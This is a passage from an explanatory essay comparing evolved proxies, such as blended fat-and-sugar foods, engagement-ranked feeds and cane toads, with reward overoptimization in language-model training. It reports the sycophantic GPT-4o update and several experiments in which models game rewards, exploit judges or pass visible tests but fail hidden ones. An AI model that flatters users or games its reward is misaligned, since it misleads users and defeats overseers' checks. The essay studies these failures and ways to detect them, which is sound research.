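Here *x* is carbohydrate's share of the calories that come from carbohydrate and fat. Pure sugar and pure oil both score 0, and a food with equal calories from each scores 1. In the 2019 trial, ultra-processed lunches and dinners scored 0.82, while the unprocessed ones scored 0.74 and 0.72. Breakfast scores hardly differed. Meals with a more even mix of carbohydrate and fat also tended to contain more calories.

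On the unprocessed diet, people created some of this evenness themselves by combining fatty items with starchy ones. The separate items they ate at lunch averaged 0.43, but the whole lunches scored 0.74. The ultra-processed items already averaged 0.65 on their own.

The blend of fat and carbohydrate may also have affected Forde and colleagues' result. Their fast menu got 33% of its calories from fat and 47% from carbohydrate, while their slow menu got 22% from fat and 53% from carbohydrate. By the same formula, the fast menu scores 0.83 and the slow menu 0.59. Forde and colleagues found that differences in macronutrients did not account for the effect of speed, but a trial that held the blend constant would test this better.

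A supernormal blend would also have to go beyond anything in nature. Fruit and meat score close to 0, but human milk gets about 59% of its fat and carbohydrate calories from fat and 41% from carbohydrate, which gives it a score of 0.82, the same as an ultra-processed lunch. So the blend is unusual for adults but not new to the species. The effect also may not be universal, since Perszyk, Hutelin and colleagues (2021), in *Fat and Carbohydrate Interact to Potentiate Food Reward in Healthy Weight*, found it in people of healthy weight but not in people with overweight or obesity.

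Brunstrom and colleagues cite an evolutionary explanation by Rogers and others that people are adapted to choose blended foods because these supply more energy before the eater feels full. If so, the preference still does what selection favoured, and harm arises because energy is no longer scarce, as Elizabeth argues about the Twinkie.

### Ultra-processed food that meets dietary guidelines

Manufacturers can make ultra-processed food with less sugar, salt and fat than usual. *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines on weight* (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of such a diet, called UPDATE, which recruited 55 staff members from a London hospital, all with overweight or obesity. Participants spent eight weeks on an ultra-processed diet and eight on a minimally processed one, in random order, with a four-week break in between. Both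 diets followed British government guidelines, and the food delivered to participants' homes was more than they needed.

Participants lost weight on both diets, 1.05% of their body weight on the ultra-processed one and 2.06% on the minimally processed one. They had previously been getting about two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food and mostly not meeting dietary guidelines, so both diets were probably an improvement. Ultra-processing alone therefore doesn't make people gain weight. But participants lost more on the minimally processed diet even though the two diets had similar nutritional targets, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

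Dicken and colleagues mention energy density as a possible reason, since their ultra-processed diet was denser. Their results also support the taste explanation more than the ward trial did. Participants rated the flavour of the ultra-processed diet higher, and all ten people who dropped out while on a diet were on the minimally processed one. But after eight weeks of minimally processed food, people reported more control over their cravings and found it easier to resist a food they had named as a favourite temptation.

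Not every trial finds overeating. In one described in *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, 43 men spent three weeks on each kind of diet and took in about as much energy on both. But the men ate at home, and the researchers had no objective check on what they ate. Ultra-processed food may also have effects that don't depend on overeating. Dolan (2026) reports in *Even when calories and nutrients match, ultraprocessed foods trigger a larger insulin surge* that an ultra-processed meal raised insulin more than a meal with nearly identical nutrients.

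None of these trials followed a company developing a product, so they do not show that companies were searching for whatever makes people overeat. Ultra-processed food has other commercial advantages. It keeps well and needs little preparation, and Hall and colleagues estimated that ingredients for 2,000 kilocalories a day cost $106 a week for their ultra-processed meals and $151 for the unprocessed ones. Still, if people buy more of what they finish quickly, a company that keeps whichever recipes sell best may end up with soft, dense food without anyone there intending it.

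### How a feed learns what to show

A social media feed has far more posts available than anyone will read, and an engagement-based ranking system chooses among them by predicting how a person will react to each one. Engineers train a network on records of what users clicked, liked, replied to and watched, and for how long. For each new post, the network estimates the probability of each reaction and the likely viewing time. The system multiplies each estimate by a weight the company has set, adds the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

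Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Prediction | Weight | A friend's holiday photos | An insult to a rival political party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a click | 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Probability of a reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Minutes of viewing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | | **0.45** | **1.02** |

The feed ranks the insult above the photos, even if the user would have preferred the photos. If the user writes an angry reply, the system adds it to the network's training data. It counts the reply as a success because it has no record of whether the user was glad to have seen the post.

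Choosing the top post from an existing pool is a form of best-of-*n* sampling, with predicted reactions as the reward. Picking the top post out of 1,500 is about 6.3 nats away from picking one at random, slightly beyond the thousand-draw range in which Gao and colleagues first fitted their formula. Writers add a second kind of pressure when they see which posts get reactions and write more like them. This changes the pool itself, much as reinforcement learning changes a policy's answers.

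*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli et al., 2023) tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they want by asking Twitter users about two sets of tweets: those Twitter's ranking system chose for them and the newest ones from accounts they followed. The ranking system showed more emotional tweets and more tweets hostile to the other political side, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets the system chose.

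Milli and colleagues also found that ranking tweets by users' stated preferences would reduce anger and hostility in the feed, but might also show people fewer opinions from the other side. Stated preferences are themselves a proxy, since people may report what they think they ought to want. The experiment therefore shows that two proxies for a user's interests diverge, and users' own judgement seems the better one for deciding whether a feed serves them.

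An interest in anger and conflict could well be an evolved proxy, since someone in a small group who ignored a quarrel might have been caught up in it later. But the experiment compared two ways of choosing tweets and did not test where people's interest came from. A feed can also cause trouble without exaggerating any cue, by showing ordinary insults much more often than a person would otherwise come across them.

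### The GPT-4o update

Chatbot developers also learn from users' reactions. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

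OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also made several other changes, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations, that had each looked beneficial separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings probably added to the shift.

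An example with invented numbers shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose that flattery lowers an answer's score on the main signal by 0.3 and raises its score on users' ratings by 0.5. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and users' ratings have 10%, flattery changes the total reward by −0.27 + 0.05 = −0.22, so training discourages it. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the change is −0.18 + 0.20 = +0.02, and training favours flattery. Even an advantage this small can make an answer style much more common over many rounds of reinforcement learning.

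Users' ratings may be especially prone to this problem because the person rating an answer is also the person it flatters. Someone reading another person's conversation has less reason to enjoy the compliments. OpenAI does not suggest this, but it would help explain why users' ratings conflicted with the main signal.

OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. Its standard tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

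OpenAI's trial with users was supposed to check the training, but it relied on the same kind of human judgement as the new reward signal. If people enjoy flattery, a flattering model will do well on both. Liu and colleagues' gold judge failed in a similar way when it gave high marks to a policy that praised its own refusals.

### Ratings of flattering answers

OpenAI's account does not separate the effect of flattery from the effects of the update's other changes, but experiments on flattery can. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people consult a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model about conflicts with other people. Those who used the sycophantic model rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict.

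To explain the effect, Cheng and colleagues examined the models' answers. The sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or address that person's point of view, which they suggest kept users focused on their own side. They found the effect across a broad population, not only among people who were vulnerable or knew little about the technology.

Being less willing to make peace isn't always bad, since some people in a conflict are in the right and have nothing to repair. But a model that hardly mentions the other person can't help users find out whether they are in the right. The experiment also compared two fixed models and did not train one on users' ratings. It shows that worse advice can get higher ratings, and when that happens, training on ratings would do harm.

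People's liking for agreement may itself be an evolved proxy. For most of human history, praise came from other people and often meant that the listener had allies or was doing something well. A chatbot's praise doesn't necessarily mean either. If this is right, flattery from a chatbot resembles an artificially sweetened drink. Neither OpenAI's account nor the experiment on conflicts tests this, and people could also have learned to like agreement during their own lives.

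### The gap that a gold reward model cannot detect

A reward model trained on people's ratings inherits whatever biases those ratings contain. Gao and colleagues point out that this creates a second source of overoptimization, in addition to the reward model's mistakes. The reward model may predict people's ratings badly, and the ratings may also differ from what people really want. One way to write the score of an answer *y* is:

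$$r(y) = q(y) + b(y) + e(y)$$

Here *q* is the quality people want, *b* is the amount by which their ratings overstate it, and *e* is the reward model's error in predicting the ratings. Suppose a flattering answer is 1 point worse than a plain one but people overrate it by 2 points. A reward model that predicts ratings perfectly will then score the flattering answer 1 point higher.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward stands in for people's ratings, so it corresponds to *q* + *b*. The gold reward falls when a policy exploits an error in the smaller reward model, so the researchers can see it. But if a policy exploits a bias in human ratings, *b* rises, and the gold reward can go up while the answers get worse. The gold-reward curves therefore measure only overoptimization against the reward model's errors.

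The two sources also need different remedies. Developers can reduce *e* by collecting more comparisons or training a larger reward model. Neither reduces *b*, because a model that predicts people's ratings more accurately also captures their weakness for flattery more accurately. The thumbs-up data in the GPT-4o update could have been a perfectly accurate record of what users liked and still pushed training in the wrong direction.

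In chatbots trained on human ratings, the failure of an evolved proxy and the failure of a reward model can combine. If an evolved liking for praise affects how people rate answers, the reward model learns to favor flattering answers and the policy learns to produce them. This can happen without anyone intending it, just as people can overeat a dish that nobody designed for overeating. Readers share the raters' bias, so flattery still appeals to them after training, unlike padding that only the reward model overrates.

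To detect the second gap, developers need a measure that doesn't depend on whether people like the answer at the time. After the update, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good, and give more weight to testers' judgement and much more to long-term user satisfaction. Tracking long-term satisfaction may catch flattery that people soon tire of, but the people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments wanted to come back to the model that flattered them, so a satisfied user who returns every day could still be getting bad advice.

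## What the differences in scale and speed imply

OpenAI began to withdraw its flattering GPT-4o update three days after completing the release. A model can also acquire a preference in a few hundred rounds of training, whereas species gain and lose inherited preferences much more slowly. KL divergence puts selection and training on a common scale, but the comparison is rough.

### Selection and training in nats

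Suppose a farmer breeds only from the best 1 in *n* of a herd. Those animals are *n* times as likely to be parents as they would be if parents were chosen at random, so the KL divergence of the farmer's choice from a random one is log *n*. The KL divergence for best-of-*n* sampling is slightly smaller, because the best of *n* draws sometimes falls outside the top 1 in *n* of all possible answers.

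*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) defines the cost of selection in one generation as this kind of divergence, for both weak and strong selection.

| Selection | Cost in nats |
|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two answers | 0.19 |
| Breeding once from the better half of a population | 0.69 |
| Keeping the best of 60,000 answers | 10.0 |
| Breeding once from the best 1 in 60,000 | 11.0 |
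| A 4% advantage for adults who can digest milk, over 3,000 years | under 0.02 |

The last row is based on a calculation in Segurel, Guarino-Vignon and colleagues (2020), *Why and when was lactase persistence selected for?* Lactase persistence is the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, as an adult. A gene variant that confers it and gives its carriers a 4% advantage would rise from a frequency of 5% to 51% in 3,000 years, or about 100 generations. In each generation the parents are almost a random sample, but the total change in frequency is a distance of 0.86 nats per copy of the gene, more than forty times the sum of the distances between the parents and a random sample in each generation.

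The two figures differ because KL divergence behaves like the square of a distance. A hundred equal steps in one direction lead a hundred times as far from the start as one step, so the divergence from the start is ten thousand times as large. Adding up the divergences of the separate steps gives only a hundred times the divergence of one step.

Divergence accumulates in a similar way in reinforcement learning. The algorithm that Gao and colleagues used discourages each update from moving the policy far from a recent version, yet the divergence from the starting policy still grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Best-of-*n* reaches its full divergence in a single round of selection. A figure in nats can therefore mean either the sum of the divergences at each step or the total divergence from the start, and the two are equal only for a single round of selection.

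Biologists also disagree about how much information selection can build up in a genome. Kimura's *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961) estimated a standard rate of about 0.29 bits per generation, or around 100 million bits in total since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago. Hledík and colleagues prove a much looser limit, which grows with population size. It would allow 600 million bits in a million generations, about 2,000 times Kimura's rate, though they think this is unlikely to have happened.

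Their limit can nearly be reached only when selection on each gene is weak. When selection is very strong, much of it just makes a variant spread faster, which adds nothing to the final result.

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a limit of about one bit per generation against the physicist David MacKay, who found that sexual reproduction allows faster progress. Worden accepts that his proof is not rigorous and that both results depend on the choice of model, but he calls MacKay's assumption about fitness absurd.

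Even measuring what selection has already achieved is difficult. One simple method estimates the information selection has created by counting the DNA sites where a change would lower fitness and allowing two bits for each. For humans, this gives at least 49 megabytes. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) shows that this method can overestimate. In a model where every site affects every other, a random genome of five million sites needs only about 17 beneficial mutations before any further single change would lower its fitness. The method then gives ten million bits, although nearly all of the sequence is still random.

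Even if everyone agreed on these figures, they would not settle the comparison with training, because they cover whole genomes, while the 10 nats of best-of-60,000 cover one answer. Divergences add up across independent answers, so a policy that has moved 10 nats on each request has moved 10,000 nats over 1,000 requests. Nobody has isolated the part of the genetic total that shaped a taste for sweetness. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence was a poor way to compare two methods of optimizing the same language model, and it is a worse way to compare a language model with a species. Measuring in nats shows that weak selection, repeated many times, can produce a large total change, but it can't show which process has optimized harder.

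### How long correction takes

Clock time is easier to compare. Cane toads reached Australia in 1935, and their poison kills many of the animals that eat them. Australia had no native toads, so its frog-eating snakes had not evolved to avoid them. According to Cane Toads in Oz's *Evolution caused by cane toads*, about half of the black snakes from toad-free areas grabbed a toad when researchers offered them one, and usually died, while snakes from areas with toads refused.

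Phillips and Shine (2006), in *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, report that snakes from areas with toads also resisted the poison better. The researchers could not teach inexperienced snakes to avoid toxic prey, and repeated small doses did not increase resistance. They concluded that the snakes had evolved in fewer than 23 generations.

Such speed requires strong selection. If toads killed half the snakes in a generation, and inherited differences determined which half, the selection in that generation would amount to 0.69 nats, thousands of times the average per generation in the milk calculation.

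Strong selection does not guarantee that a population will recover. Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, counted two species of large monitor lizard at 45 sites. One species collapsed when toads arrived and had not recovered at most of the sites, some of which toads had occupied for up to 80 years. The other was largely unaffected, perhaps because it had more kinds of food available.

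A cue can also change because another species is evolving. In Hawaii, the fly *Ormia ochracea* finds male crickets by their song and leaves larvae that kill them. Some males now produce a quieter purr that female crickets can still find. Broder, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) played the purr and the old song from traps in a field where both kinds of male live, and the old song caught about 24 times as many flies per trap (*Behavioral responses of a parasitoid fly to rapidly evolving host signals*). The flies have no other known host in Hawaii, so selection should favour those that can find purring males. But as long as some males sing the old song, a fly that prefers it can reproduce.

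People have had longer to adapt to milk. The earliest known carrier of the Eurasian variant for lactase persistence lived in Ukraine about 5,960 years ago. Segurel and colleagues examined DNA from 1,434 ancient people and found that the variant's frequency in Europe was about 1% between 5,000 and 4,000 years ago, and averaged 31% over the past 3,000 years. In Central Asia it stayed near 6%, although herders there depend heavily on milk. They ferment the milk, so bacteria digest some of the lactose, which relieves most of the symptoms of lactose intolerance. *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence* describes a separate variant that spread in Africa, so genetic correction has happened more than once. But the custom of fermenting milk achieved much the same result without it.

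Refined sugar became cheap enough for most British households during the nineteenth century, about six generations ago. If a gene variant that protected people from sugar had started at a frequency of 5% with the same 4% advantage, it would have reached only about 6% by now.

A training run is short by comparison. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies for about 460 steps. Each policy wrote two new stories for each of 192 prompts at every step, or about 177,000 stories in total. A run of this size typically takes hours or days.

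| Case | Time since the change | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Black snakes and cane toads | fewer than 23 generations | snakes in toad areas avoid toads and resist the poison |
| The more vulnerable monitor lizard | up to 80 years | no recovery at most sites |
| Flies and purring crickets | recent | flies still prefer the old song |
| Milk in Europe | about 6,000 years | many adults can digest it |
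| Cheap sugar in Britain | about six generations | too little time for much genetic change |
| GPT-4o's flattery | three days | OpenAI began to withdraw the update |

### Failure can outrun correction

The lizards show that an evolved failure can do its damage long before selection corrects it. Overoptimization can likewise do damage long before a training run ends. Raychev and colleagues trained small judges on the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter gold judge, used them to train the policies, and then had the gold judge rate the policies' stories. With a small judge that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, the largest policy's gold rating peaked around step 130, with more than two-thirds of the run remaining. A developer who checked only at the end would have missed the peak.

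Collecting more human comparisons may not keep up with a long training run. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each extra nat requires about 2.7 times as much data. If 1,000 comparisons support about 7 nats, and the divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, doubling the length of the run would take the policy to about 28 nats and require about a trillion comparisons. This calculation is pessimistic because a good reward model would generalize beyond the answers compared and need fewer.

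Developers can also change the reward model while the policy is changing. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. It proposes feeding the reward model information from inside the policy network, so that the reward model adapts as the policy does. Natural selection has no equivalent, since snakes' preferences adjust to toads only as some snakes survive and reproduce more than others.

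Training therefore goes wrong faster than selection, and is corrected faster. Selection has the advantage of working without anyone noticing the problem. It killed snakes that ate toads without anyone's involvement, whereas OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the flattering model. But selection responds only to harm that reduces the number of descendants, while developers can correct any fault they find.

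### Fullness, bodily cost and scores without limits

An animal's body often limits how far it can follow a proxy. People eventually feel full, though dense food delays the feeling, and gull chicks lose interest in a model they see too often. But these limits can fail, as they do with addictive drugs, and a snake that eats a toxic toad may die from a single meal.

A judge that scores answers one request at a time has no such response to repetition. Raychev and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with a judge that gave verdicts without reasoning first. When the policy's gold rating was at its highest, 94% of its stories had the same opening line. A person reading a dozen of them would soon be bored, but the judge compared only two at a time, so it did not penalize repetition across prompts.

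In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case with models that answer questions about images. The reward was +5 for one exact phrase of refusal and −1 for anything else, however often the model had already used the phrase. Depending on the training algorithm, a much larger model classed between 45% and 68% of the answers as reward hacking, meaning that they earned reward without doing the task properly. GRPO, the most consistently resistant algorithm, scales each reward against those of other answers to the same request, which Yao and colleagues think weakens the effect of an extreme score.

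Some scores do have a ceiling, such as full marks on a rubric. Most of the policies that Liu and colleagues trained against judges without reasoning reached the top score while their gold scores fell. A ceiling limits the reward for a bad answer, but training on the score won't discourage a bad answer that already gets full marks.

The closest equivalent in training to strain on the body is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Raychev and colleagues tried five penalty strengths and compared the results using Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons. With the strongest penalty, the gold rating never rose above about 380, while with the weakest it reached 1,122. The runs were too short to show a decline under the weakest penalty, so they don't show that it is safe. They do show that a penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization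 can also prevent most of the improvement.

### One judge for every copy

About half of the black snakes from toad-free areas left the toad alone. Because animals differ in this way, a new danger rarely harms all of them, and selection can favor those that avoid it. Copies of a language model have the same weights, so a fault learned from one reward model is present in every copy.

Reward models do vary. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight of them, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of answers in which one is good and the other exploits a known weakness. On average, the models ranked the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs, but each had weak spots, which differed from model to model. In the hedge stripping category, one 3-billion-parameter model ranked the good answer higher only 21% of the time, much worse than guessing. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller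 ones in most categories.

Developers could use this variety by training against several reward models at once. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reduced overoptimization. The method should help most when the models make different mistakes. It would have done less against the self-praising refusals that Liu and colleagues found, since these also fooled a judge that wasn't used in training. Raychev and colleagues note a similar risk in their own experiment, where the policies, the small judges and the gold judge all came from the same model family and may share preferences.

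Identical copies also make correction easier. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) discusses instructions that developers refine automatically and reuse for many requests. A misleading instruction can affect a whole class of later answers, but developers can inspect it, compare it with earlier versions and restore one of them. They can also restore earlier weights, although weights are much harder to read than instructions. By contrast, snakes in one valley can pass their resistance to snakes in another only by breeding with them.

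### Measuring a run and stopping it

Biologists can measure a population, as Pettit and colleagues did with the lizards, but they can't return it to an earlier state. A developer who saves copies of a policy during training can go back to the best one. In one of Raychev and colleagues' comparisons, a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while a policy trained with a judge that had received no special training was at 542 by the same step. Training the judge would therefore have looked worthwhile to a developer who kept the version from the peak, but not to one who kept the last version.

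The judge's accuracy on a fixed set of examples does not help much in finding the peak, as Liu and colleagues' results had already suggested. Raychev and colleagues saved one judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version that was 79.2% accurate produced a better policy than a later one that was 82.3% accurate.

Yao and colleagues propose taking the answers whose reward has risen since reinforcement learning began and measuring what share of them are reward hacking. If this share is higher than the share among all answers, the extra reward is going disproportionately to bad answers. Developers can run this check during training, but they still need a trustworthy judge to decide which answers are bad.

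Even a gold measure that seems sound may be unreliable. The gold judge usually rated policies trained with judges that gave immediate verdicts above those trained with reasoning judges. But when Raychev and colleagues had another model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the supposedly better policy in only 42. Developers can stop training early, which is an advantage over evolution, but they may stop at the peak of the wrong measure.

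### Do more capable policies overoptimize faster?

If larger policies were better at exploiting a judge, the time available for correction would shrink as models grew. In 2022 Gao and colleagues found little sign of this. Their two policies reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy also moved less far from its starting point in the same number of steps. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

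Newer experiments give mixed results. With Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judge, the gold ratings of the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter policies peaked near the end of the run, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion one around step 130. This looks like faster overoptimization in larger policies, although the largest also reached the highest peak. With a judge of the same size that gave its verdict immediately, the largest policy kept improving until step 450. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but their results don't establish the cause. They also measured optimization in steps, whereas Gao and colleagues measured it in KL divergence.

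*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also reports more exploitation by larger models. In its test environment, a 1.5-billion-parameter model exploited the reward in 8% of cases, while three models from different families, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, did so in 45% to 50%. Hacking appeared only in models that also showed measurable signs of having learned how the evaluator worked.

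Yao and colleagues found the opposite when models had to decide whether to answer or refuse a question about an image. One reward checked only the form of the answer and strongly encouraged refusal. A second reward also compared the answer with a reference.

| Policy size (parameters) | Hacking when the reward checked only form | Hacking when it also checked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
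| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

Larger models hacked the reward less, but the poor reward was still unsafe. With the reward that checked only form, the judge rated 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers as worse than its answers before reinforcement learning.

Coding agents show a similar pattern. *SpecBench* (2026) compares their results on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden results was smaller for more capable agents, but even the best had one.

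The difficulty of the shortcut may explain much of the disagreement. Refusing every question takes no skill, and a small model that can't do the real task well gains more from it than a larger model, which can often earn the reward by doing the task. Learning how a judge works and exploiting it takes more ability, so larger models would be better at it. No experiment has yet varied shortcut difficulty and policy size together, so this explanation is still a guess.

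The judge's size also matters. When Raychev and colleagues kept the policy at 4 billion parameters and increased the judge from 4 to 14 billion, using judges that gave immediate verdicts, the highest gold rating rose from 1,488 to 1,719. Developers who train a larger policy against the same judge therefore change both the policy's ability and how far it exceeds the judge's. A gull faces a comparable change when the cuckoos or biologists around it become more skilful and its preferences stay the same.
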